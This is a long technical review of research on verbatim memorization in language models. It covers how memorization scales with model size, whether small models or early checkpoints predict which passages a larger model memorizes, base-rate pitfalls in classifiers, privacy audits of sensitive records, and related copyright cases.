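A larger model has room to memorize more text, but that doesn't explain why it also needs fewer copies of a passage to memorize it. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) studied both effects using data with no meaning or grammar. Transformers are the type of neural network behind almost all current language models.

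Nguyen and colleagues generated 100,000 sequences of 100 random bits. They ranked the sequences and presented each with a frequency proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the hundredth appeared a hundredth as often as the first. Real text is similarly uneven, with a few passages recurring often and most rarely. The models predicted each bit from the ones before it. A sequence counted as memorized once a model got 90% of its bits right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

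The models' capacity grew in proportion to their number of parameters, at about 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. They memorized sequences roughly in order of frequency, so a larger model's memorized set would contain a smaller one's and extend to less frequent sequences. Under these conditions, a model a tenth the size of the target would predict the target's memorized set with near-perfect precision and about 10% recall, and a list of sequence frequencies would be enough to work out which sequences larger models would memorize next. The memorized sets of larger Pythia models also nearly contain those of smaller ones, but the sets grow far more slowly with model size.

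Larger models also memorized faster, partly because models get better at memorizing as they train. Rarer sequences needed fewer presentations than common ones. In the 12-layer models, the number needed was proportional to rank^−0.7, so a sequence ten times rarer needed about a fifth as many. Models usually finish memorizing rare sequences later in training, when each presentation has a greater effect.

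From this, Nguyen and colleagues calculated how the speed of memorization changes during training:

speed ∝ (training time)^β, where β = α / (1 − α)

Here α is the exponent that describes how quickly the number of required presentations falls. It is 0.7 for the 12-layer models and 0.85 for single-layer models, which gives β values of about 2.3 and 5.7. When β is about 2.3, doubling the training time makes memorization about five times faster. The exponent was about the same at every size, but memorization kept speeding up for longer in larger models.

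Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of practice by replacing all the sequences with new random ones partway through training. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after training on them once.

The researchers attribute larger models' faster memorization to the different roles of attention and feed-forward layers. Attention layers, which combine information from earlier positions, learn a general way to identify a sequence. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, store how that sequence continues. The finished model had forgotten the original sequences, but it recalled them with above-chance accuracy after the researchers restored its old feed-forward layers. On this account, a larger model memorizes faster because its attention layers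 can pass on more information about each sequence.

If language models work the same way, this could explain why recollection grows fastest. Larger models would need fewer copies of a passage to memorize it, so they could memorize rarer passages. The experiments by Wei and colleagues are consistent with this, since their 8B model began to memorize inserted text after fewer repetitions than their 1B model.

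But Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that random strings are not language. A language model also has to learn reusable patterns, and they don't know whether this would strengthen or weaken the effect. Their 90% threshold is also much looser than an exact match of 32 tokens. "Rare" means something different here too, because even the least frequent sequence appeared about 40 times in a 12-layer run (calculated from the number of training steps and the batch size), which Prashanth and colleagues would have classed as recitation.

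*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* proposes three factors that may together determine how readily a model memorizes: its remaining capacity, its linguistic competence, and the other data that takes up the same capacity. The position paper offers them to explain why models seem to memorize text most readily 10–20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity before that. Earlier in training, a model may lack the linguistic competence to encode a passage word for word.

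The same three factors could also apply to model size. A larger model has more capacity and a better command of language, while the competing data is the same for every model in the Pythia suite. These differences would fit the growth in recollected and free text, but nobody has yet turned the three factors into a formula that predicts how much a model will memorize, let alone which passages.

### Memorizing text or predicting it well

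Another possible explanation is that a larger model reproduces more of its training text simply because its greater linguistic competence makes it better at predicting text. The position paper summarizes controlled experiments by Huang and colleagues from 2024, which found that verbatim memorization requires a fair amount of repetition and is closely tied to a model's general language ability. If so, the two explanations will be hard to separate.

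A model can reproduce text that its developers removed from the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) listed 151,598 sequences that a model had memorized, filtered them out of the data and trained a new model, which still completed some of them.

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* offers a way to estimate how common this is without training another model. Suppose a model continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". It may have memorized that sentence, or it may give "John Doe" a high probability in many contexts. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, who wrote the paper, therefore count an ending as memorized only if it passes two tests:

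P(ending | its own opening) > m

P(ending | its own opening) / P(ending) > n

The first test checks that the model is reasonably likely to produce the ending. In the second test, P(ending) is the average probability of the ending after 5,000 unrelated passages drawn at random from the training data. A high ratio means the ending depends on its particular opening. The name "Leon Jaworski" after "special prosecutor" had a ratio of only 3, while "South Atlantic Sea Zone", in what looks like a line from a data file, had a ratio of 4,052.

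Tiwari and colleagues applied the tests to Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and to three sizes of LLaMA. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that passed the first test failed the second. The failure rate was highest for names only four tokens long. About 40% failed even in a set of 50-token endings that each followed its opening just once in the training data.

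The share that passed both tests generally fell as the models grew. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that larger models increasingly reproduce text by generalizing from common or similar passages. But the number that passed rose with size, so better prediction seems to add to memorization in larger models without replacing it.

The trend also depends on the threshold n. Tiwari and colleagues calculated it separately for each model, using text that is easy to predict, and they warn that this doesn't guarantee the same error rate across models. Small models also spread their probabilities more evenly, which compresses the ratio. These differences in calibration could explain some of the apparent trend.

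The ratio has been checked only on a small scale against counterfactual memorization, which compares models trained with and without a given text. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71 across 50 passages in a 124-million-parameter model.

The metric can detect endings that are common everywhere, but not endings that are easy to work out from the opening. If a passage counts from 181 to 190, a good model will continue with 191 whether or not it has seen the passage. That continuation is very unlikely after a random opening, so it would have a high ratio and could pass as memorized.

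Prediction alone doesn't explain the growth in exact matches, since larger GPT-2 models did no better on the Pile than smaller ones. But Carlini and colleagues found that a GPT-2 model was nearly twice as accurate with 950 tokens of context as with 50, so a longer prompt makes the ending easier to guess. The Pythia test gives only 32 tokens of context, which leaves less to guess from. Prediction probably matters most for names and stock phrases, and least for long passages with unusual wording.

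### How much of the mismatch is chance

The 6.9B Pythia model memorized 79.5% of the sequences that the 12B model memorized. To judge that figure, we would need to know how well one 12B model predicts another that differs only in its random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. If two such models shared only 80% of their memorized sequences, 79.5% would be about as good as anyone could expect from the smaller model.

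The original suite has only one run of each model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and used them to study task performance, linguistic representations and the phases of training. Average accuracy was mostly consistent between runs of the same size, but individual answers varied more. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between runs was about 0.5 at the end of training, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

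That figure shows that models with similar average scores can differ a good deal on particular items. It can't serve as a noise floor for memorization, though, because small models are often close to guessing on such questions. On the same scale, the agreement between the memorized sets of the 6.9B and 12B models is about 0.83 (calculated from precision and recall).

Researchers could also use these models to measure a noise floor for memorization, though only up to 410 million parameters. Each seed shuffles the documents differently before they are packed into training blocks, so the blocks begin at different places in different runs. Repeating the original test on the first 64 tokens of each block would therefore compare different passages. Researchers would need to choose a fixed list of passages from the Pile and test every run on it.

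The closest available evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who repeated the training run without the removed sequences and checked which ones each new model still completed. The number completed was fairly stable from run to run, but they describe the overlap as "not very high". Likewise, across model sizes, the total is easier to predict than the specific sequences. But none of the retrained models had seen the removed sequences in training, so many were probably borderline cases. Results should vary less for text that a model has seen hundreds of times.

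An older experiment also suggests that chance considerably affects which examples a model memorizes. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) used two separate groups of models to rank training examples by how strongly models memorized them. The two rankings varied considerably when the groups were small and began to settle only at 192 models. The paper's other experiments used 400. However, the models trained on different random subsets of the data, so the seed was not the only difference between them.

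Some disagreements may come from the prompts. Two training sequences can have the same opening and different endings, but greedy decoding produces only one ending. For sequences that occurred 100 times, Carlini and colleagues found that 32.6% of the outputs appeared somewhere in the training data, while only 15.8% matched the ending they were testing. Two models could have memorized both endings and still get different results because greedy decoding produces a different ending from each model.

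Even models of the same size, trained on the same text, can memorize different passages if the text is arranged differently during training. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on about 103 billion tokens of web text and repeated book excerpts. One model was trained on all the text in its normal order. The other was trained with the middle of every book excerpt, and of half the web documents, moved to the end, so that it had to predict the middle from the text on either side.

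The two models performed almost equally well on standard benchmarks, but the normally trained model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing 3,279 of the tested book passages exactly, compared with 2,230 for the other model. Using the other model to predict which passages the normally trained one had memorized would therefore give a recall of at most 68%.

By that measure, each model could also produce passages that the other could not. The normally trained model had a 58.8% chance of producing one passage, while the other had a 0.06% chance. For another passage, the chances were 0.02% and 20.5%. In both cases, the chances differ by a factor of about 900. There was only one run of each kind at this size, so the differences could partly be random variation. Still, an engineer should train the test model with the same data and objective as the target.

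### Which explanation matters most

The reason for the missing recall depends on how far apart the models are in size. For the 70M model, the small size of its memorized set accounts for all but 0.009 of the shortfall, so chance can explain very little of it.

Chance could matter much more for the 6.9B model. The size of its memorized set allows a recall of up to 0.899. If two 12B runs shared 88% of their memorized sets, and the 6.9B model's set were equally reliable, its expected recall would be 0.899 × 0.88, or 0.79. That is almost exactly the actual figure, so no difference in kind would be needed to explain the shortfall. If the two runs shared 95%, the expected recall would be 0.85, and about 0.06 of the shortfall would need another explanation.

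The most plausible reasons a larger model memorizes more are that it has more capacity and memorizes faster, although the clearest evidence for faster memorization comes from random bits. An engineer can't predict from either reason which additional passages a larger model will memorize. In the random-bit experiment, frequency was enough to predict this. Frequency is less useful in real text, where Prashanth and colleagues found that once a sequence has more than five duplicates, further copies hardly change its chance of being memorized. Most of the sequences that the 12B model adds have more than five duplicates.

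## Signals that forecast better than the memorized set

A memorized set records only whether each sequence was memorized, and for a small model the answer is nearly always no. An engineer can get more detail by counting how often a passage occurs in the training data, checking how close a small model comes to reproducing it, or examining how training on other text affects its memorization. How useful each measurement is for a forecast depends on what the engineer needs before taking it.

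| Signal | What it requires | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication count, repetition, compressibility | The training data | Before any training |
| A smaller model's loss or near misses | A finished small model | Before the target's run |
| Loss and gradients at a checkpoint | Part of the target's run | During the run |
| The finished target's perplexity or internal activity | The whole run | After the run |

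The signals in the last row can help explain memorization, but they come too late to forecast it. By then, an engineer has the finished target model and can run the 32-token test on it directly.

### Predicting from the text alone

Text features take the least compute of these signals because they can be calculated without a model. Prashanth and colleagues studied them for the deduplicated Pythia models. For each sequence, they counted exact duplicates, passages with a similar meaning, and passages whose openings differed by only a few characters. They also recorded how common its tokens were, whether it followed a repeating or counting pattern, and how short a Huffman code could make it. A Huffman code gives frequent symbols short codes and rare symbols long ones, so a passage built from a few recurring tokens compresses well even if it doesn't follow a strict pattern. The type of text is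 also a signal, since the models memorized a larger share of code than of ordinary language at every model size and in every category.

The evidence on compressibility is mixed. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes an "Entropy-Memorization Law" that other researchers proposed in 2025. Under the proposed law, memorization scores depend linearly on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a text's tokens are, and simpler text is easier to memorize. But *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) reports partly conflicting results from an experiment with random strings drawn from a 26-letter alphabet. Making the letter "a" more common lowered the entropy from 4.7 bits per letter to as little as 1 bit. Models predicted the low-entropy strings better at first, when they could only guess, but took longer to memorize them.

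Both results could be right, because the 32-token test doesn't distinguish a good guess from stored text. Simple text leaves little to store, so a model can pass the test early. Regularity may not help when a model has to store the exact sequence.

Text features therefore predict some completions that are not memorization in the strict sense. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) took 1,000 sequences that a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model could complete word for word, replaced every verbatim copy in the training data with other text, and trained the model again. The new model still completed a significant share of the sequences, much as Liu and colleagues had found with their own filtered data. A forecast based on repetition and simplicity would flag many such sequences, which is correct if the engineer cares only about what the model outputs.

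*Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models are less likely to memorize training samples that have very similar openings but widely varying full texts. A standard legal opening that leads to hundreds of different contracts gives the model little information about which one follows. An engineer could look for such openings before training.

Position is another feature the engineer knows in advance. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) used a statistical test to detect traces of particular training data in a language model. It found stronger traces of text that came late in training, as Lesci and colleagues did with Pythia. It also tested 64-token samples from six positions within the training blocks, and samples from the very beginning gave the strongest signal. The 2023 Pythia test uses only the beginning of each block, so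 its memorization rates may be somewhat too high for text in the middle. This is only a suggestion, because a statistical trace is much weaker than word-for-word reproduction.

Token frequency is the clearest example of the limits of text features. Memorized sequences tend to have more frequent tokens, but some have rare ones, and some sequences with frequent tokens are not memorized. In the five model families whose token counts Chen and colleagues could look up, the average token frequency of memorized sequences also fell as models grew, so a cutoff chosen for a small model would be too strict for a large one.

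*A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* compared the frequency of the prompt's last token with that of the continuation's first token. For sequences that the 12B Pythia model had not memorized, the continuation's first token was on average about 1 billion occurrences rarer. For memorized sequences, it was 39 million occurrences more common, but for half-memorized sequences it was 237 million more common, so this measure doesn't rank sequences by how much of them the model had memorized.

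### Combining features, and a classifier that came too late

To combine their features, Prashanth and colleagues used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

P(memorized) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a feature, each w is the weight the regression learns for it, and b is a constant. The researchers fitted one version to all sequences and another with separate regressions for recitation, reconstruction and recollection. A third version also had three groups, but they chose the boundaries by search. The best split found used Huffman code length and duplication count.

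The version with the three named categories was better calibrated and more accurate overall, but it had low precision for recollection. The regression was therefore weakest on rare text, where an engineer would most want to find private details. The paper shows the scores only in a chart, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

The learned weights differ between categories. More copies made recollection more likely but had little effect on recitation. A rare token anywhere in a rare sequence made memorization less likely. Memorization was more likely in every category when the continuation was predictable, and in every category except reconstruction when the prompt was unpredictable. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that an unusual prompt works like a unique index entry, because only one continuation follows it. This fits the finding about openings that lead to many different texts.

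However, the regression needs a trained model as well as the text, because one of its features is perplexity. If that model is the finished target, the prediction comes only after training is over. Perplexity from a small model would solve this problem, but it might not work as well.

An earlier classifier relied even more on the finished model. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* describes a separate transformer trained to label each generated token as matching the training text or not. Its inputs were the finished model's last-layer embeddings, which are the numbers from which that model computes its next-token probabilities, and statistics such as entropy. On 32-token continuations from the 12B Pythia model, it labelled 80.8% of tokens correctly but got all 32 labels right for only 6.4% of sequences.

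If the errors had been independent, the classifier would have got all 32 tokens right only about 0.1% of the time (0.808³²). The errors therefore clustered, with some sequences much easier to label than others. The easy ones were mostly sequences that the model had not memorized. The token accuracy is also hard to judge because the published table doesn't show how often a constant answer of "no match" would be right. The researchers describe the classifier as a tool for analysis, and performance was not their main aim.

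### What a small model's near misses could add

The most direct way to improve on the 2023 test would be to keep the small model but measure its output in more detail. One option is the loss, the average of −log(probability) over the true tokens, which is low when the model predicts a passage well. Another is the rank of each true token, the number of tokens to which the model assigns a higher probability. A rank of zero at all 32 positions is an exact match, and ranks would also distinguish a passage with 31 zeros and a single 1 from one with ranks in the thousands.

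*A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* contains a rough version of such a comparison. The researchers sorted sequences into five bands by memorization score and tracked which ones changed bands between the 410M and 2.8B models, and between the 2.8B and 12B models. Most stayed in the same band, including over 90% of the highly memorized ones. A few highly memorized sequences dropped to a low band in the larger model, which the researchers attribute partly to chance.

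These movements don't show a forecast's recall, because the bands differ so much in size. Nearly all sequences are in the lowest bands, so if only 3 in 1,000 of those became fully memorized in the 12B model, they would still make up almost a fifth of its memorized set. To find the recall, researchers would have to start from the 12B model's memorized set and look up each sequence's earlier score.

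*Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) uses small-model ranks for a related purpose, to test whether a large model has seen a text. A small model picks out a token that is hard to guess from its context, and the researchers then ask the large model to fill it in. A correct answer suggests that the large model remembers the text. The researchers use a small model to pick the token because it memorizes less. The method therefore relies on the large model filling in tokens that the small model can't guess, and it doesn't predict which of those tokens the large model will also miss.

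As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of whether a small model's loss or ranks predict which individual sequences a larger model memorizes, for Pythia or any other open suite. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* still lists forecasting this as an open problem.

### Why averages transfer between sizes when single passages don't

Small models do predict one aspect of memorization in large ones, the average effect of training on a batch. Lesci and colleagues tracked this effect across checkpoints and call the resulting grid of averages a memorization profile. The 410M model's profile correlated strongly with the 12B model's. The effects were weaker in small models, and the 70M model showed no detectable lasting effect.

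Each number in a profile covers about a million sequences. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, with 1,024 sequences per step, so Lesci and colleagues treated all the text between two checkpoints as one group and sampled 100 sequences from it. The result describes how strongly a model retains the average sequence in the group, but doesn't identify which sequences the model can recite.

Lesci and colleagues chose averages because the effect on a single sequence is hard to estimate. Averaging also removes much of what makes individual sequences unpredictable. For example, suppose the effect of training varies between groups in the same way in a small and a large model, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose each sequence also deviates from its group's average, with a standard deviation of 3, and these deviations are unrelated between the two models.

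correlation for single sequences = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10

correlation for averages of 100 = 1 / (1 + 9/100) = 0.92

The models are the same in both lines. In the averages, the individual deviations mostly cancel and leave the shared trend.

Part of that trend probably comes from the training schedule. The immediate effect of a batch rises and falls with the learning rate, which follows the same pattern at every Pythia size. A small model can therefore show the schedule's effects even if it contains no information about a particular phone number.

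Two other studies also found that small and large models agree on averages. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that a change in training data generally affects small and large models in the same way, but models about 370 times smaller than the target were poor predictors. Von Arx and Dieudonné used 1-billion-parameter models to repeat their comparison of two ways of arranging training text. Those models reproduced too few passages exactly for a stable comparison, so they instead measured how much the output overlapped with the original. By that measure, the differences between the two arrangements matched those in the 3-billion-parameter models.

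### What gradients at an early checkpoint reveal

The most detailed attempt to predict single sequences comes from Eichin and colleagues, who worked with early checkpoints of the target. Their method begins with the loss on one sequence and splits each change in it into contributions from the different parts of a training step:

change in loss = contributions of the training sequences in the batch + contribution of momentum + contribution of weight decay

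Momentum carries over part of the previous updates, and weight decay pulls every parameter slightly toward zero. Each contribution is then a product of three factors:

contribution = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment)

Sensitivity is how much the loss on the sequence changes when the parameters change. Update size is how far this part of the step moves the parameters. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that would reduce the loss fastest, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The findings on overwriting are based on alignment.

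Suppose a sequence has a sensitivity of 2, and training on it moves the parameters by 0.01 with an alignment of 0.25. Its loss then falls by 0.005. An equally large update from other text, with an alignment of −0.05, raises the loss by 0.001. Five of those would undo the gain. (These numbers are invented.)

The equation is exact if researchers have the full training state. Without Pythia's optimizer state, Eichin and colleagues had to leave out momentum, so their features are approximations.

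Eichin and colleagues tested whether the features separate memorized from unmemorized text on the same 128 sequences per model, 64 memorized and 64 controls. Their classifier computes a weighted sum of the features, measured at one checkpoint at a time, and predicts memorization if the sum exceeds 0.5. They fitted it on about five sixths of the sequences and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with a different held-out group until they had tested every sequence.

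They compared the loss alone with the loss plus five features from the decomposition: sensitivity, the size of the update the sequence itself would cause, and its alignment with that update, with updates from other text, and with weight decay. The values in the last column are calculated.

| Model and training step | Features | Accuracy | Correct out of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, step 10,000 | Decomposition only | 75.0% | 96 |
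| 1B, step 10,000 | Loss only | 84.4% | 108 |
| 1B, step 10,000 | Both | 90.6% | 116 |
| 1B, step 40,000 | Both | 96.1% | 123 |
| 6.9B, step 10,000 | Loss only | 77.3% | 99 |
| 6.9B, step 10,000 | Both | 88.3% | 113 |

Step 10,000 is 7% of the way through training, less than half as far as the earliest checkpoint in the 2023 study. Even before step 256, every version of the classifier was right 67–69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

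Adding the features corrected a net 8 sequences in the 1B model and 14 in the 6.9B model. The gain in the 1B model is modest for a sample of 128 sequences, where an accuracy of 90.6% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. In the 6.9B model, the loss alone reached a comparable accuracy only at the final checkpoint. Eichin and colleagues attribute this to larger models also predicting the control text well, which makes a low loss weaker evidence that the model will memorize a sequence.

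Once the classifier had the loss, the size of a sequence's own update and its alignment with that update added little. Early in training, the most useful additions were sensitivity, alignment with other text, and alignment with weight decay. The loss measures how well the model currently predicts a sequence, and these features add some information about how well that ability will last through further training.

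### Why larger models forget less

The decomposition also suggests why larger models retain more. Other text overwrites recited sequences, mostly in the lower layers, and this overwriting weakens as models grow. Weight decay also works against these sequences in small models, but its effect weakens with size too. In the largest models that Eichin and colleagues examined, it slightly helped memorization on average.

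They don't establish why the pressure weakens. A larger model may spread its updates over more parameters, so that learning one text interferes less with what it learned from another. Whatever the reason, a small model may learn a passage and then lose it, while a larger one trained on the same text keeps it. The finished small model's memorized set would not show this.

Eichin and colleagues also say that their results contradict earlier findings that larger models memorize faster. The conflict may arise partly because they drew each model's sequences from its own memorized set, and a larger model's set includes more difficult text. Nguyen and colleagues, who found faster memorization in larger models, gave models of every size the same kind of random sequences.

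### What the classifier has not been shown to do

Eichin and colleagues call the classifier a proof of concept. It predicts the later behaviour of the same model, not a larger one. It also learns from sequences whose outcomes are known from the finished model. For a new run, the engineer would need outcomes from another source, such as a finished small model, and nobody has shown that the learned weights carry over.

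The choice of sequences may make the task easier. All the controls came from the end of the training data, which the early checkpoints had not reached. By step 40,000, a model trained on deduplicated data would have gone through about 40% of its text, probably including many of the memorized sequences. A low loss on a sequence at that point could partly reflect that the model had already seen it. The sample also leaves out code, and half of its memorized sequences are recollected, compared with 13% in the 12B model's full set.

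The compute required is a further obstacle. To measure sensitivity, Eichin and colleagues compute gradients at 100 points along each parameter update, so a 64-token sequence requires processing 6,400 tokens, about three times the length of a full training block. Applying the method to every block at just one checkpoint would therefore take roughly three times as much compute as the whole training run. They agree that this is infeasible and suggest looking for substitutes that need less compute among the gradients that training already produces.

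Partial matches, in which a model reproduces short runs of tokens from a text, are one alternative that takes little compute. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, partial matches appear before the model can reproduce the whole text. Larger Pythia models showed a wider gap in partial matches between texts they later memorized and texts they did not. The signal was less reliable in the 1.4B model, where partial matches decreased for texts memorized in the later rounds. Fine-tuning repeats a small dataset several times, so the result may not hold for the original training run, in which a model may see a rare passage only once.

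### High accuracy when memorization is rare

Half of the sequences in Eichin and colleagues' sample are memorized, compared with only 1.62% of those in the 12B model's training data. To show how much this difference matters, the following calculation applies a classifier to 100,000 typical training sequences, assuming that it correctly flags 96.1% of memorized sequences and correctly identifies 96.1% of the others as not memorized. The right-hand column uses the 2023 results for the first 12B checkpoint, which flags a sequence only if the checkpoint reproduces all 32 tokens.

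| Out of 100,000 sequences, 1,620 of them memorized | Classifier, 96.1% both ways | Exact match at the first 12B checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 1,557 | 810 |
| Missed memorizations | 63 | 810 |
| False alarms | 3,837 | 72 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 29% | 92% |
| Chance of memorization if there is no alarm | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 122 |

Fewer than a third of the sequences the classifier flags as memorized really are. Unmemorized sequences outnumber memorized ones by about 60 to 1, so wrongly flagging 3.9% of them produces more false alarms than there are memorized sequences. The share of correct flags falls where memorization is rarer. The 96.1% figure comes from the 1B model, which memorized about 0.89% of its sequences, and at that rate only 18% of flags would be correct. For a type of text that the model memorizes once in 1,000 cases, the share would be about 2%.

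Even so, the classifier might suit an engineer better. Biderman and colleagues consider a missed memorization far worse than a false alarm, and the classifier misses 63 memorizations while the exact match misses 810. But if the engineer checks 100 independent passages that the model would never memorize, there is a 98% chance of at least one false alarm, so an engineer who stopped at the first alarm would almost never finish a run.

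On a balanced sample, the exact match would be only about 75% accurate, because it misses half of the memorized sequences. But in realistic data, nine in ten of the sequences it flags are memorized. Accuracy on a balanced sample is therefore a poor guide to how the two methods would compare in practice.

The assumption that the classifier makes both kinds of error equally often also matters a great deal. A classifier that caught 92.3% of memorized sequences and cleared 99.9% of the others would have the same 96.1% accuracy on a balanced sample, but 94% of its alarms would be correct. Eichin and colleagues' sample is too small to distinguish these cases. It contains 64 controls per model, and even if the classifier had cleared all 64, its true false-alarm rate could still be above 4%. Measuring a rate near 0.1% would require testing many thousands of unmemorized sequences.

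## What small-model tests can and cannot show about data retained by a larger model

A developer may test a small model to learn whether its next large one will leak customer records, and a researcher may do the same to find out whether a new training method reduces memorization. Both are making claims about a model they haven't tested, and some claims carry over much better than others.

| Claim about the large model | What comparisons between sizes found | How far to trust it |
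|---|---|---|
| It will memorize roughly this share of its data | Small Pythia models gave a forecast of 1.4% for the 12B model, which memorized 1.62% | Roughly, within one model family |
| Duplication, or some other factor, will raise or lower memorization | Deduplication cut the number of memorized sequences by 20% in Pythia 410M and 21% in Pythia 12B | Direction well, exact size less well |
| It will memorize this passage, because the small model did | True of 88–96% of such passages in Pythia | Well, if both models train on the same data |
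| It will not memorize this passage, because the small model did not | Small Pythia models missed 20–80% of what the 12B model memorized | Poorly |

Deduplication reduced memorization by 16% in the 70M model, 26% in the 1.4B model, and 20–21% at the other sizes with usable counts, as calculated from the totals for the two Pythia suites. An engineer who had tested deduplication only on the 410M model would have predicted its average effect on the 12B model almost exactly.

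Forecasts of the overall share depend on the trend continuing, and one experiment suggests that it does not always do so. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), a paper on software for training models on supercomputers, researchers took already trained Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and trained them further on long Wikipedia articles. The models saw one group of 200 articles once, another group four times and another six times, and did not see a control group. The researchers checked whether each model could complete the last 50 tokens of an article exactly.

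After six passes, the models with 1 to 13 billion parameters had memorized less than 1% of the articles on average, while Llama 2 70B had memorized 47% and Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 67%. Models of that larger size memorized about 5% after a single pass. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted these rates.

Part of the jump may come from testing for 50 correct tokens in a row. Raising the chance of getting each token right from 90% to 98.5% raises the chance of passing from 0.5% to 47%. The researchers also used the same learning rate at every size. Larger models commonly train at lower rates, so the 70B models may have changed unusually fast. The 405B model memorized more slowly than the 70B models, probably because these settings did not suit it, and the researchers ran it only once. But it had already memorized over 10% of the control articles during its original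 training, far more than any smaller Llama 3.1 model had.

### An audit of 10,000 records

Suppose an engineer tests a list of sensitive sequences on a 70M model and deletes the ones it reproduces, leaving 10,000. If these sequences otherwise behave like average Pythia data, the 12B model will still memorize about 131 of them. The other rows show the result for larger test models. All the results are calculated from the precision and recall that Biderman and colleagues published.

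| Test model that reproduced none of the 10,000 | Expected number that the 12B model memorizes |
|---|---|
| No test | 162 |
| 70M | 131 |
| 1.0B | 80 |
| 1.4B | 73 |
| 2.8B | 56 |
| 6.9B | 34 |

The test would need a recall of about 99.4% to bring the expected number of missed sequences below one. Even the 12B model's own checkpoint at 86% of training has a recall of 91.6%, so it would miss about 14 sequences.

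The 70M model would have memorized about 33 of 10,000 average sequences. If it reproduces none of the engineer's 10,000 sequences, and none were deleted to get that result, the list is clearly not average and 131 is probably too high. The engineer can then use the count of zero to estimate an upper limit on the small model's rate for such text. A reasonable limit is 3 in 10,000, because at that rate the model would have only about a 5% chance of reproducing none of the sequences.

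In the deduplicated suite, the 12B model memorized 13.5 times as many recollected sequences (those that are neither heavily duplicated nor simply patterned) as the 70M model, so the limit of 3 sequences from a clean 70M result becomes about 40 for the 12B model. The 12B model memorized only 1.2 times as many as the 6.9B model, so a clean 6.9B result gives a limit of about 4 for the 12B model.

These bounds assume that the records are independent and that sensitive text scales like other memorized text, which nobody has checked. The engineer also can't use them to identify which records are at risk. Still, a small model can help bound the number of leaks even when it can't show that any particular record is safe.

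### Why personal records may differ from the average

Many personal records occur only once, so they are much safer than the 1.62% average, which comes largely from heavily repeated text.

Other personal records can be repeated many times, such as an email quoted in each reply or a company's contact page copied across dozens of websites. The 12B Pythia model's memorization rate on Enron emails was 3.07%, nearly twice its average for all text, although the Enron test required 50 matching tokens instead of 32. The table above would probably understate the risk for a list that resembled those emails.

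The test also checks whether a model reproduces whole sequences, while the harm may come from a few tokens. If a model gets a comma wrong but the phone number right, it has failed to reproduce the sequence but has still leaked the number. Conversely, a model may reproduce the standard notice at the bottom of an email without revealing anything about the sender.

A failed extraction is weak evidence that even the tested model has not memorized the data. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks that extract training data, explains the limits of this research to lawyers in *Privacy, copyright and generative models*. The studies he describes search for personal information, use adversarial prompts to measure the worst case, and report lower bounds on the amount memorized. An engineer who relies on a clean small-model audit therefore makes two uncertain inferences: that the small model has not memorized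 the records because the test failed to extract them, and that the large model won't memorize them either.

Engineers deciding what to test may also find outdated advice. The 2026 position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, whose first author also led the 2023 study, still repeats the uncorrected draft's claim that checkpoints are better predictors than smaller finished models.

### Copyright and particular works

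Copyright disputes concern particular books, songs or images, so an average memorization rate is of little use in them. More than 100 lawsuits over generative AI were pending in 2026, according to the law review article *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* by Mark Lemley and A. Feder Cooper. Most challenge the use of copyrighted works for training, and a growing number allege that a model's output copies a work.

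Courts have also begun to consider whether a model itself contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its output. That year, an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of the photo agency Getty's images. US courts had not yet decided the question when the article appeared.

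Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find that a language model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Lemley discloses that he has represented AI developers in some of the cases they discuss. If they are right, a test of a smaller model is at best indirect evidence, because the legal question is what someone can extract from the model in dispute.

A legal scholar similarly argues in *Scholarship how courts should treat AI models memorization of some content* (2025), a post on the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, that plaintiffs should have to show an infringing output, and that the statistical likelihood of every model memorizing something is not enough to prove a copy of a specific work. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't use a low average memorization rate to rule out a copy of a specific novel.

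*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that extracting copyrighted text from a model does not by itself establish that the model holds a copy, partly because the user helps to produce the output. On this view, even extracting text from the large model itself would not settle the legal question.

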